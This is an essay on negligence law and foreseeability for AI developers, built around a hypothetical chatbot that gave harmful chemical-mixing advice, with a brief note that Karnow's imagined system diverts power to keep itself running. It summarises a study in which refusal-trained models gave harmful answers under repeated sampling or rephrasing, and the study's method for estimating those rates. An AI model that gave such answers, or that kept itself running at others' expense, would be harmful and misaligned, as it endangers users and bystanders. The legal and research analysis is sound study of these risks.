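# Unpredictable AI Behavior and Foreseeability in Negligence Claims Against AI Developers

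## What must an injured person prove, and where does foreseeability come in?

Negligence is the part of American tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) that requires a person or company to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is mostly state law, and judges rather than legislatures made most of it, so the rules vary from state to state. In every state, however, the defendant (the party being sued) is liable only for foreseeable harm, meaning the kind of harm that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated.

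Courts have only recently had to apply that limit to companies that train AI models. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose models reached state and federal courts within the last few years, and that tort law will largely govern how developers build and release these models until legislatures regulate them more firmly.

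In a hypothetical case, a man who has quarreled with his neighbor for months asks a chatbot how to make a smell bad enough to drive somebody out of an apartment. The chatbot gives him instructions for mixing two cleaning products in a bucket. He follows them and leaves the bucket at the neighbor's door, expecting only a bad smell. The mixture gives off a poisonous gas, and the neighbor spends two weeks in hospital with damaged lungs. The company behind the chatbot is both its developer (it trained the model) and its deployer (it built the service that people use). Its staff tested the model for months before release and never saw it produce these instructions. The neighbor sues the company for negligence.

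It is not strange that the company never saw the answer, because nobody writes a language model's answers in advance. A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text, and billions of numerical settings, called weights, determine the result. Nobody sets the weights by hand. A training program runs enormous quantities of text through the model, including much of the internet, and adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers then train it further on narrower material ("fine-tuning") and by reinforcement learning, in which the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This training shapes the model's tendencies, but developers cannot simply read the weights to find out how the chatbot will answer a man who wants to make a stink.

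A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A small change in the question's wording can shift the probabilities considerably. Rare answers are easy to miss in testing. If the chatbot would give the dangerous recipe once in every 100,000 conversations of this sort, a team that ran 10,000 of them would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of seeing it. Ten million such conversations with the public would produce it about a hundred times.

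The company can resist the neighbor's claim by arguing that nobody could have predicted what the model did. Some defendants may go further and raise an autonomy defense, arguing that the AI, not the company, caused the harm. The company can also argue that the man with the bucket is to blame, and that his misuse of the chatbot is a superseding cause, meaning an act by someone else that comes between the company's conduct and the injury and ends the company's liability. Foreseeability matters here too, because courts commonly ask whether the defendant should have expected the other person's wrongdoing.

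### The five elements

The neighbor must show that each of five elements is more likely than not true. The first is that the company owed the neighbor a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care. The judge decides whether this duty exists. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants seldom contest this element, because modern courts tend to recognize a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others.

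The injured person must next prove breach, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. The jury ordinarily decides this by comparing what the company did with what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. As Choi describes it, the standard is the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert. Ignorance of a common safety technique is no excuse, and neither is following industry practice if the whole industry is lax. But a developer need not have adopted cutting-edge research that few people use yet.

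The neighbor must then show factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened but for the company's carelessness. Proving that the recipe came from the chatbot is easy, but proving that a careful company would have caught it may be much harder. If the company shows that no reasonable amount of extra testing would have caught it, the claim can fail here, however careless the testing was.

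Proximate cause limits liability by excluding harm too remote from the careless act. The injury must also be of a kind that the law compensates. Damaged lungs qualify, but lost profits alone usually do not, and courts have often rejected claims for emotional distress with no physical component. The jury decides breach, factual cause and proximate cause, unless the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could disagree, in which case the judge may decide the issue "as a matter of law."

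The neighbor might add a claim for strict product liability, which in principle requires proof that the product was defective but not that its makers were careless. In practice, strict liability and negligence have become more alike because, as Choi observes, ideas of reasonableness now govern most of product liability. The neighbor would also have to persuade a court that a chatbot, which company staff manage and alter behind the scenes, is a "product" at all. Negligence is available either way, which is one reason Abungu (2026) concentrates on it in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because product liability fits poorly where a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, or uses the model only inside the company.

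### Three questions under one word

Judges and juries ask a different question about foreseeability at each stage of a negligence case, which explains some of the confusion about the term. In 1930 the tort scholar Leon Green complained that a negligence case seemed to go through the "ponderous process" of foreseeability three times. Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* quotes his complaint and reports a law teacher's suggestion that the word has little fixed meaning left.

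When deciding breach, the jury considers risk in general. It weighs how likely it seemed before the accident that someone would be hurt, and how badly, against the burden of preventing the harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a federal appeals court expressed this comparison as a formula. An omission is careless when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of a loss and L its size. Suppose more testing of answers about household chemicals would have cost the company $50,000, and a reasonable developer would have put the chance of a serious poisoning at one in a hundred and the loss at $10 million. Then P × L is $100,000, and skipping the tests was careless. If the chance were one in a thousand, P × L would be $10,000 and skipping them would have been reasonable.

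The injury that actually followed does not enter into this calculation. Cardi gives the example of two friends who drink the same amount and pass out at the wheel on the way home. One knocks down a mailbox, and the other hits a parked car and kills two teenagers. They will owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each created the same range of foreseeable dangers. So at this stage the neighbor need not show that anyone could have predicted this recipe. The neighbor need only show that a reasonable developer would have expected a chatbot that answers questions about cleaning products to get somebody poisoned, and would have done more to prevent it.

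When deciding proximate cause, the jury considers the particular injury and the particular person. In Connecticut, for example, the test is whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk" that the defendant created. A plaintiff (the person suing) who has proved carelessness can still lose because the type of injury, the way it happened or the person injured was unforeseeable, though courts differ over how closely what happened must match what was foreseeable.

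The duty question should be whether companies that release chatbots owe care to people in the neighbor's position, which is the most abstract of the three questions. Cardi complains that judges rarely keep it that abstract. When a judge asks whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable risk, the judge is deciding whether the defendant behaved reasonably, which is breach. A judge who asks whether this plaintiff or this injury was foreseeable is deciding proximate cause. In both cases, the judge is deciding a question that belongs to the jury.

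### Cardozo, Andrews and the package of fireworks

The argument over where foreseeability belongs goes back to an accident on a railroad platform in New York. A man carrying a package jumped onto a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to pull him in while another pushed him from behind, and they knocked the package onto the rails. It was wrapped in newspaper, and nothing about it suggested that it held fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and the shock threw down some scales at the other end of the platform, which struck Helen Palsgraf as she waited for a train. She won at trial and on the first appeal. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928), the state's highest court dismissed her case by four votes to three.

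Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the guards may have wronged the man with the package but had not wronged her. Carelessness toward one person is not a wrong to another whom nobody could have foreseen would be in danger. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," Cardozo wrote. The guards had no reason to perceive a risk to someone standing so far away, so they owed her no duty, and the court did not have to consider how far liability for consequences extends. Cardozo allowed that the range of foreseeable danger is sometimes a question for the jury, when reasonable people could reach different conclusions.

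Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. Once the guards had acted carelessly, they had wronged whoever got hurt, and the remaining question was proximate cause, or how far to trace the consequences. Andrews admitted that there was little logic in where courts draw that line. They rely on convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice, which he called "practical politics." They consider foreseeability, along with distance in time and space and the number of intervening causes. But Andrews applied foresight at a later point than Cardozo did. He took the explosion as given and asked whether it could be expected to injure a person perhaps twenty-five or thirty feet away, and he thought it obviously could.

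Under Cardozo's approach, the judge asks whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen danger to people living near its users. For the neighbor, the answer is probably yes, since people who mix chemicals in apartment buildings have neighbors. The answer is less clear for a cyclist hit by the ambulance on its way to the hospital. Andrews would say that the company owed the cyclist a duty of care too, and would leave the connection to be argued as proximate cause. Choi expects courts to divide in the same way over free AI services whose users injure distant strangers. Some may find no duty, while others may prefer to treat the problem as one of proximate cause.

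### Taking foreseeability out of duty

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes systematic statements of the common law, has since taken a position closer to Andrews's. Under section 7 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm (2010), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. A judge may make an exception for a whole class of cases, but must give a reason of principle or policy. The drafters explain in comment j that foreseeability should play no part in that decision and should be left to the jury.

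A Restatement binds only courts that have adopted it, and Steenson (2023), in *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, found a mixed reception. Iowa, New Mexico and Nebraska adopted the approach. Arizona's courts also leave foreseeability out of duty, but they still require the injured person to prove that a duty exists. Delaware, Indiana and Kansas rejected the approach. Delaware's highest court called it "too wide a leap" and worried that a presumed duty would extend to bars that serve drunken customers, a matter the court had always left to the legislature. Steenson thinks this worry is misplaced because the Restatement lets judges limit duties on policy grounds.

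The underlying disagreement is about how far to trust juries. An appeals judge in Kentucky warned of catastrophe if juries took over the judge's function. In Texas, Justice Don Willett worried instead that judges would do the jury's work. A visitor had sued over a robbery and assault at an apartment complex, and the trial judge held a two-day hearing with opposing experts before ruling that the owner owed no duty. Willett remarked that the judge had weighed much the same factors a jury would weigh in deciding whether the owner was negligent.

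Most states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviewed the case law of every American jurisdiction and found foreseeability "nearly ubiquitous" in duty decisions. Abungu, who relies on the survey, reports that little has changed since. States divided about equally among those that stressed the foreseeability of the harm, of the plaintiff, or of the risk, and those that stressed none of these in particular. They also differed in how specifically they framed the question. Most courts looked at the individual plaintiff's injury or risk. Others said they asked only whether the injury belonged to a foreseeable class, but often considered the specific facts anyway. A handful did reason by category and left the specific injury to proximate cause.

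This difference could decide the neighbor's case. A judge in the first group may ask whether anyone could have foreseen that this chatbot would give this recipe to this man, and may well say no. A judge in the last group asks whether releasing a chatbot that gives practical advice to millions of people creates some general risk of bodily injury, which is hard to deny. Abungu proposes that courts in states that treat foreseeability as part of duty ask the broader question when autonomous AI agents cause injuries.

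### Why the stage matters

Because a judge decides whether the company owed a duty, the company can dispute it at the start of the case by filing a motion to dismiss (called a demurrer in California's state courts). In the motion, the company argues that the alleged facts, even if true, would not create liability. By then the neighbor has normally had no discovery, the phase of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The best evidence of what the company could have foreseen is in its own test results, user complaints and internal warnings. If the judge rules that the output was unforeseeable and that the company therefore owed no duty, the suit ends before the neighbor can see the records that might prove otherwise.

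Judges can also use duty to end a case later, after the parties have gathered evidence but before trial. Gaytan (2015), in *The Palsgraf "Duty" Debate Resolved*, describes suits over a crash at a New Mexico shopping center. The plaintiffs said the owners should have put up better signs and barriers. Two trial judges held that the accident was unforeseeable as a matter of law and that no duty existed. The state's supreme court disagreed with that reasoning in *Rodriguez v. Del Sol* (2014). According to Justia's summary, judges in the state must give specific policy reasons, unrelated to foreseeability, before they deny or limit a duty. They may still throw out a case in which the harm was plainly unforeseeable, but only by ruling on breach or legal cause.

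If a court treats foreseeability as part of breach or proximate cause, a judge can end the case on that ground only by concluding that no reasonable jury could find for the injured person. If the court treats it as part of duty, the judge can decide it without that deference to the jury. In the Iowa Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), a driver had crashed after coming upon a trampoline that the wind had blown from a yard onto a country road. The trial judge ruled for the trampoline's owners, who had argued that they owed no duty because nobody could have foreseen it ending up there. The supreme court adopted the Restatement's approach, which starts from a general duty, and sent the case back. Smith (2021) concludes in *A Dereliction of Duty* that the same court has since often failed to start from that duty.

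Cardi, writing while the Restatement was still in draft, expected it to change who wins only at the margins, because judges would still dismiss hopeless cases under the stricter test. *An Empirical Assessment of the Foreseeability Test* (Edwards 2024) compared states over time and found little sign that it matters whether courts consider foreseeability under duty or under proximate cause. Who considers it did seem to matter, since accidental deaths and infant mortality rose where judges decided. That evidence is suggestive at most, because infant mortality is only distantly related to rulings on duty, and other changes in the same states and years could explain the increases.

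## How exactly must a harm have been foreseeable?

The judge or jury must decide what exactly the company should have foreseen. If the harm is described broadly, the neighbor wins, because anybody at the company could have foreseen that a chatbot with millions of users would sooner or later play a part in some injury. The neighbor loses on the same facts if the company had to foresee that the chatbot would tell this man to mix these two products, which nobody there did.

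Courts in the United States and other common-law countries usually take a middle position, requiring that the type of harm was foreseeable but not the sequence of events that led to it or the extent of the injury. Judges developed this rule through a series of unusual accident cases, several of them British or Australian. Those decisions do not bind American courts, but American courts reason in much the same way.

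### Type, manner and extent

In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound*, a ship taking on fuel in Sydney Harbour, carelessly spilled a large quantity of furnace oil. The oil drifted to a wharf where Morts Dock was repairing another ship by welding. The dock's manager stopped the welding, made inquiries, concluded that the oil would not burn on water and let the welders carry on. About two days later, hot metal set light to some cotton waste floating in the oil. The oil caught fire and the wharf burned.

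Under *Re Polemis* (1921), English law made a careless defendant pay for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. In that case, dock workers dropped a plank into a ship's hold, striking a spark that ignited petrol vapor and burned the ship. The Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from Australia, abandoned the rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). The trial judge had found that the *Wagon Mound*'s operators could not reasonably have known that furnace oil spilled on water would burn. They could have foreseen that it would foul the dock's slipways, and it did. The Privy Council held that this minor, foreseeable damage did not make them liable for the major, unforeseeable fire.

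*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) limited how far defendants could rely on that ruling. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone on a tea break, leaving an open manhole with a canvas tent over it and paraffin warning lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent. The lamp fell into the hole, its paraffin vaporized and exploded, and the younger boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords, then the highest court for such appeals, ruled for him because a child who plays with a paraffin lamp may well get burned, as he had been. Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable."

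An American court had already gone further in *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case that Rane (2024) describes in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. A young employee was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of one machine, its fur soaked in gasoline, and caught fire at the heater. It ran back into the machine, which exploded. The company argued that nobody could have foreseen a burning rat. The court still held it liable, because an explosion is a foreseeable danger of using gasoline near an open flame.

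Two older decisions that Abungu cites are nearly as strange. In one, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it hit the passenger in a second crash. In the other, a taxi struck a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while workers were removing the taxi. Both courts found the harm foreseeable. A claim can still fail because of how the injury happened, but these cases suggest that the events would have to be even stranger.

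*Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1983) is especially useful because the court said how specifically the harm had to be foreseeable. Charles Bigbee was in a telephone booth beside a busy Los Angeles boulevard late at night when he saw a car coming at him. He tried to get out, but the door jammed and the car hit the booth. The driver had allegedly been drinking. Bigbee sued the companies responsible for the booth, and a trial judge ended the case, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The California Supreme Court sent it back for a jury to consider. It held that only the general character of the event had to be foreseeable, in this case "being struck by a car while standing in a phone booth." The companies did not have to foresee this particular driver, her drinking or the jammed door. A car had also knocked down an earlier booth at the same spot, which made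 the danger hard to deny.

The rule that the extent of a harm need not be foreseeable is less contested. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), a splash of molten metal burned an English worker's lip. The burn set off a cancer in tissue that was already vulnerable, and he died of it. His employer was liable for the death because it should have foreseen a burn. American courts follow the same principle, often under the name of the "eggshell skull" rule. If the neighbor in the chatbot case had weak lungs and died when a healthier person would only have coughed for a day, that vulnerability would not excuse the company from liability.

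*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) reached the opposite result and is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*. A worker in an English factory knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of extremely hot molten chemical. No splash hurt anyone, but a minute or two later the heat broke down the material of the cover, and the bath erupted and burned Doughty, who was standing nearby. Industry had used such covers for some twenty years without anyone suspecting this could happen. Doughty's lawyers argued that a splash was foreseeable, that a splash would have burned him, and that the eruption was only another way of getting burned by the same liquid. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. Lord Pearce, who had coined the "variant" phrase the year before, was one of the judges, and he thought it unrealistic to call the eruption a variant of splashing.

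The injury in both cases was a burn, but the judges in *Hughes* described the type of harm as burns, while the judges in *Doughty* described it as burns from a splash. Had they swapped descriptions, both cases might have come out differently. One could still defend both results by pointing to what people knew, since everyone knows that a paraffin lamp is dangerous to leave near a child, while nobody knew that the cover was dangerous in the bath.

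### The scope of the risk

The Restatement (Third) of Torts tries to reduce this freedom by tying the description of the harm to the reason the defendant was at fault. Under the scope-of-the-risk test in section 29, a defendant is liable only for physical harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (wrongful under tort law). The test serves the same purpose as "proximate cause," a term the drafters avoid because they consider it misleading.

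The Restatement illustrates the test with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a friend's young daughter. She drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing her the gun was careless, and the broken toe would not have happened otherwise. But the hunter is not liable for the toe, because what made the act careless was the risk that she might shoot someone, not the weight of the gun.

A jury applying section 29 to the neighbor's case would first identify what the company did wrong, such as skipping a round of tests on answers about household chemicals. It would then ask why skipping them was careless. The natural answer is that a user who follows bad advice about chemicals may poison or burn himself or someone nearby. Finally, the jury would ask whether the neighbor's injury was one of the harms the tests were meant to prevent, and lung damage from a poisonous gas plainly is. If the neighbor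 had instead tripped over the bucket in a dark hallway and broken an ankle, the claim should fail, because a bucket of clean water would have caused the same injury.

The test can also be stated with the *Carroll Towing* formula. When conduct threatens several kinds of injury, P × L is a sum with one term for each kind, and a harm falls within the scope of the risk if it belongs to one of those terms. In the neighbor's case, the danger of poisoning came to $100,000, and the tests would have cost $50,000. Suppose a reasonable developer would also have counted a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire causing a $5 million loss. That adds $5,000, for a total of $105,000. On this reading a fire is also within the scope of the risk, although the danger of fire alone would not have justified the tests. The broken ankle is outside it because it belongs to none of the terms.

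This makes it harder for either side to choose whichever description of the harm suits it. A neighbor who proves breach by showing that the company neglected chemical safety must then show a chemical-safety injury. The company cannot concede that it should have tested for poisonous recipes and then object that it did not foresee this one. But the test moves some of the uncertainty to breach, because a lawyer can also describe the carelessness broadly ("releasing an undertested chatbot") or narrowly ("failing to test for this pair of products"). The drafters acknowledge that they can offer no rule for how general the description should be, and leave it to judgment and argument.

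### Three descriptions of the neighbor's injury

Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to insist on the particular chain of events. In Abungu's example, an AI agent that schedules hospital operations wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, causing the patient's death. The developer would say that an unusual interaction between the agent's planning methods and the hospital's data produced the error, and that no reasonable developer could have predicted it. The patient's family would say that an agent that decides who gets surgery first may put someone in the wrong place, and that patients can die as a result.

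The neighbor's case allows at least three descriptions:

- **This exact answer.** The company should have foreseen that the chatbot would recommend these two products, in these words, to a man who asked about a smell.
- **Dangerous instructions.** The company should have foreseen that the chatbot would give practical advice that exposes someone to poisonous fumes, burns or the like.
- **Harm of some kind from a chatbot.** The company should have foreseen that somebody would come to grief through using it.

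No decision described above supports requiring developers to foresee a chatbot's exact answer. The wording of the answer is part of the manner in which the harm came about, and *Hughes* did not require anyone to foresee the vaporizing paraffin, nor did *United Novelty* require anyone to foresee the rat. Since a chatbot's wording varies, a rule that required developers to foresee it would protect them in practically every case, however careless they had been.

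The widest description fails for the opposite reason. Every product with enough users will hurt someone, so "harm of some kind" is always foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. This description also contradicts the cases. The operators of the *Wagon Mound* could have foreseen some kind of damage from spilled oil, and the dock did suffer some, so they would have had to pay for the wharf. The railroad in *Palsgraf* would also have been liable, since careless handling of passengers and packages can obviously injure somebody in a station. Karnow, whose doubts about AI liability come up below, is right that it is not enough for people to expect software to cause some unspecified kind of damage.

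The remaining description, dangerous instructions, is about as general as the one the California court chose for the telephone booth. It includes a hazard (bad practical advice) and a type of injury (bodily harm from following it), and leaves out the words, the products and the man's quarrel. Courts following *Bigbee* or section 29 should accept it. The man's intention to drive out his neighbor raises a separate problem, because it may make his act a superseding cause, but it does not change the type of harm.

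The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had recommended a mixture that every chemist believed to be harmless, and the mixture gave off a poisonous gas only because of a previously unobserved reaction with a new kind of plastic in the bucket. That would resemble *Doughty*, and the company should probably win. The model's unpredictability would be irrelevant, since a chemistry teacher who gave the same advice in a letter would win too. In the original case, the mixture's danger was common knowledge among people who work with chemicals, and the only surprise was that the model recommended it.

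Even after a court chooses the right level of description for the harm, foreseeability depends on evidence of what a reasonable defendant would have known. The *Wagon Mound* fire led to a second lawsuit, by the owners of the ship under repair. On the evidence in that case, the judge found that a ship's engineer would have seen a slight but real possibility of fire, and in 1966 the Privy Council held the same defendant liable for the same fire. In the first case, the dock company had a reason not to argue that fire was foreseeable, because its own decision to keep welding would then have looked careless and could have defeated its claim. Developers' internal test records could similarly affect what a court finds foreseeable in a suit over a chatbot.

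### Do systems that learn break the rule?

For thirty years, some lawyers have doubted that the ordinary rule can cope with software that works out its own responses. Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, imagined an air traffic control system called Alef. It consists of many programs, written by different people and sometimes by other programs, which exchange data and alter one another as they run. Alef might handle the same arrival differently from one day to the next because it is designed to choose afresh each time. Karnow predicted that it would sooner or later make a "pathological" decision, one both unexpected and destructive. It might mistake a plane's sudden descent to avoid a collision for fuel trouble. Or it might detect that proximity warnings sound long before any real danger and start routing planes closer to obstacles.

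Karnow accepted that a defendant need only have foreseen the type of harm. But he thought nobody could foresee Alef's specific pathological judgments, and concluded that courts should treat them as superseding causes, like a freak storm. He had authority for excluding consequences so unlikely as to be "preposterous." He also argued from the purpose of liability, which makes sense when it falls on someone who could prevent the next accident. Programmers can forbid a particular mistake once they know of it, but not in advance, and if they forbid too much beforehand, the system loses the flexibility that made it worth building. He wrote that nobody could prevent these accidents short of banning such systems.

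The argument is weakest where it moves from the type of harm to the specific judgment. A collision between aircraft is an obvious risk of a faulty air traffic control system, and Alef's misreading of a warning is only the manner in which the collision comes about. Karnow reasons the same way about a real disk controller that corrupted data when it ran with certain new operating systems. He argues that neither manufacturer could be liable because no reasonable person would have predicted the cause of the failure. But lost data is the harm one would expect from a bad disk controller, and the courts in *Hughes* and *United Novelty* both imposed liability for accidents with surprising causes.

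Karnow's argument about prevention is stronger, though it concerns breach. If no reasonable precaution would have helped, the developer was not careless, and the claim fails whether or not the harm was foreseeable. The argument does not help a developer who skipped a precaution that a reasonable one would have taken. Karnow's worry about tracing an accident through hundreds of interacting programs by different makers is also valid, but it concerns factual cause and hardly arises when one company trained the model and runs the service.

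Karnow maintained this position in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (Karnow, 2013), suggesting that negligence and strict liability would probably both be insufficient to hold companies liable for truly autonomous robots. Rachum-Twaig (2020) likewise considers present law inadequate for AI-based robots, whose actions he describes as "almost inherently unforeseeable."

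*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that negligence requires only a foreseeable category of harm. It is foreseeable that an AI system will make errors, and usually foreseeable what those errors will do. For example, diagnostic tools will misread scans, and self-driving cars will hit things. Herbosch thinks much of the worry comes from treating AI as a more exceptional technology than it is. A company that relies on an imperfect system is taking a risk, and courts have long experience of deciding whether a risk was reasonable. They already do this in medical malpractice cases, even though doctors cannot predict which patients will do badly.

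Abungu reports a similar view from the law professor Gabriel Weil, who wrote in 2024 about using tort law to reduce the risk of AI catastrophes. Weil concedes that foreseeability is in real doubt when harm comes from misuse or from complicated failures of alignment (making a model behave as intended). He therefore urges judges to take a "capacious" view when deciding proximate cause, and to hold developers liable if they should have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected.

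Rane takes the broadest view, arguing that if developers know models sometimes behave erratically, then erratic behavior is itself a foreseeable risk, whatever form it takes. Rane concludes that anyone who deploys such a model should take reasonable precautions or not deploy it at all. This is a good answer to a developer who argues that the model did something strange, but "erratic behavior" does not name a type of harm. The company in *United Novelty* was liable because gasoline poses a known, specific danger that the court could identify. Someone suing over a chatbot still has to identify the harm its erratic behavior was likely to cause.

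None of these writers can predict how a given judge will rule. Abungu cites van der Merwe and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how courts would decide which injuries from AI are unforeseeable, and adds that two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident. Karnow similarly observed in 1996 that what one judge finds unforeseeable is perfectly predictable to another. The split between *Hughes* and *Doughty* supports them, as do the two *Wagon Mound* cases. Still, judges should disagree less when a familiar product does a familiar kind of damage. A judge who accepts the ordinary rule would find it hard to call a poisoning from bad chemical advice a new type of harm.

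### When the type of harm is itself new

In one of Karnow's examples, Alef diverts electricity from nearby homes to keep itself running. Suppose that this stops a patient's breathing machine. The harm looks new if one considers only the system's purpose, air traffic control, so the narrow view would protect the developers. But Karnow's description of Alef includes programs that give it priority access to power supplies. A developer who gives a system control over electricity that other people need can foresee that those people may lose power, and that some of them depend on it medically.

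An example of a truly new type of harm has to be stranger. Suppose a company sells a voice assistant and trains it by reinforcement learning to keep people listening. After months of daily use, some listeners develop a lasting balance disorder that doctors have never recorded, and one of them falls down the stairs. Suppose the company was also careless, because it never properly tested the assistant's advice about medicines.

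Under section 29 the injured listener should lose on that theory, because the untested medical advice had nothing to do with the fall. If the listener argues instead that the company should have tested the voice itself, the jury must ask what harms a reasonable developer would have feared. On the facts given, nobody had reason to fear a disorder of balance, so this claim should fail too, as the claim for unforeseeable fire damage did in *The Wagon Mound*. Karnow's conclusion is right here, and it follows from the ordinary rule without special treatment for machines.

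Herbosch would have to agree, since a category of harm that nobody could foresee fails his own requirement. He admits that the position may change as AI agents become more autonomous, and that a future "strong AI," with general abilities like a person's, could make even the category of harm unpredictable. He is confident about present systems because he assumes that they do specific tasks with readily identifiable dangers. That assumption is already harder to defend. Abungu describes agents that write software, operate websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent could cause many more harms than a tool that reads scans, but those harms need not be of unknown types. People already do to one another most of what a computer agent could do to them, such as stealing from them, shutting off a service they need or giving them bad instructions.

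Under Weil's approach, the outcome of the voice assistant case could depend on how the court describes the general risk. If the risk is "bodily injury from a voice designed to hold attention," a judge might find that the company should have anticipated it, perhaps by analogy with the known effects of loud sound on the ear. If it is "disorders of balance," the claim fails. Judges may disagree in a case like this, as van der Merwe and colleagues expect. Rane's argument would favor the listener, because the company knew that training can produce unexpected behavior. But it does so only by treating any injury as the result of one very general risk, which is equivalent to choosing the widest description and would come close to strict liability.

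Abungu's proposal would let the listener past the duty stage if an assistant that only talks counts as an autonomous agent, which it might not. He frames the duty question broadly, to cover any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction. That category is nearly as wide as "harm of some kind," but developers could still argue to the jury that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

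The listener may then have no claim against anybody. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) address this gap in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*. They think that some AI systems can cause categories of harm that are unforeseeable in the legal sense, but they do not want courts to stretch the rules to cover them, because developers could then not estimate their exposure and might abandon useful products. They propose a guarantee scheme modeled on those that protect customers when financial firms fail. The AI industry would pay for at least part of it, and it would compensate people whose lawsuits have little prospect of success because the conduct or the type of harm was unforeseeable. The scheme would be much better for the listener than losing in court, though the neighbor with the damaged lungs should not need it.

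A type of harm also stops being new once it is known. After doctors have published the first cases of the balance disorder, a company that keeps the same voice in service can foresee further cases, and the ordinary rule applies to them.

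## What can a developer know in advance about its model?

The company in the neighbor's case may admit that poisonings from bad advice are foreseeable in general but insist that it did not know its own model would give any. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court treats a defendant as knowing whatever reasonable inquiry would have revealed. The neighbor therefore has to prove that a reasonable developer would have looked for the danger and found it, but not that anyone at the company knew of it.

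Some writers think a developer can learn little in advance about how its model will behave. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that the autonomy of AI systems obscures the foreseeability on which older doctrines depend. They cite the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that the maker of a machine that learns "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour."

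That argument conflates three claims: that a developer cannot predict a particular answer, that it cannot predict how often its model will misbehave in a familiar way, and that it cannot predict what new kinds of misbehavior will appear. The evidence supports the claim about particular answers, mostly contradicts the claim about rates, and is mixed on new kinds of misbehavior.

### Particular answers

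Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will answer, because the software picks each word partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single try can miss. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email to extract banking details, to five fairly small models trained to refuse such requests. When each model gave only its most likely answer, four of the five complied with 1.6% of the requests or fewer. The researchers then put each request to each model 10,000 times and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer. That share rose from 1.6% to 74% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for the most resistant model.

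The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. The researchers had another model rephrase the requests in 25 ways without changing their meaning. Phi-4, one of the five models, had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Under the worst rephrasing, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread," the chance was nearly one in five.

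These results help a developer who says its staff never saw the harmful answer, but not one who says nobody could have known it was possible, because Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate such probabilities with little computation. They make a copy of the model and push it toward harmful answers by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. The altered copy often gives harmful answers, and the researchers correct for the alteration by weighting each one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the copy would.

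Suppose the copy gives a certain harmful answer once in 10 tries and the original would give it once in 100,000. The researchers then count each appearance as one ten-thousandth of an appearance, which brings the estimate from one in 10 down to the correct rate of one in 100,000. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, which the developer has and the neighbor does not.

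### How often a known failure will happen

A one-in-a-million failure sounds negligible, but a popular chatbot holds many millions of conversations. If each conversation has the same small chance p of producing the failure, the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000,000 the results are:

| Conversations | Failures expected on average | Chance of at least one |
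|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A company can thus be practically certain that the failure will happen to somebody without knowing to whom or when. Catching it beforehand is much harder, because by the same calculation testers need three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A team that runs 2,000 has a one in 500 chance.

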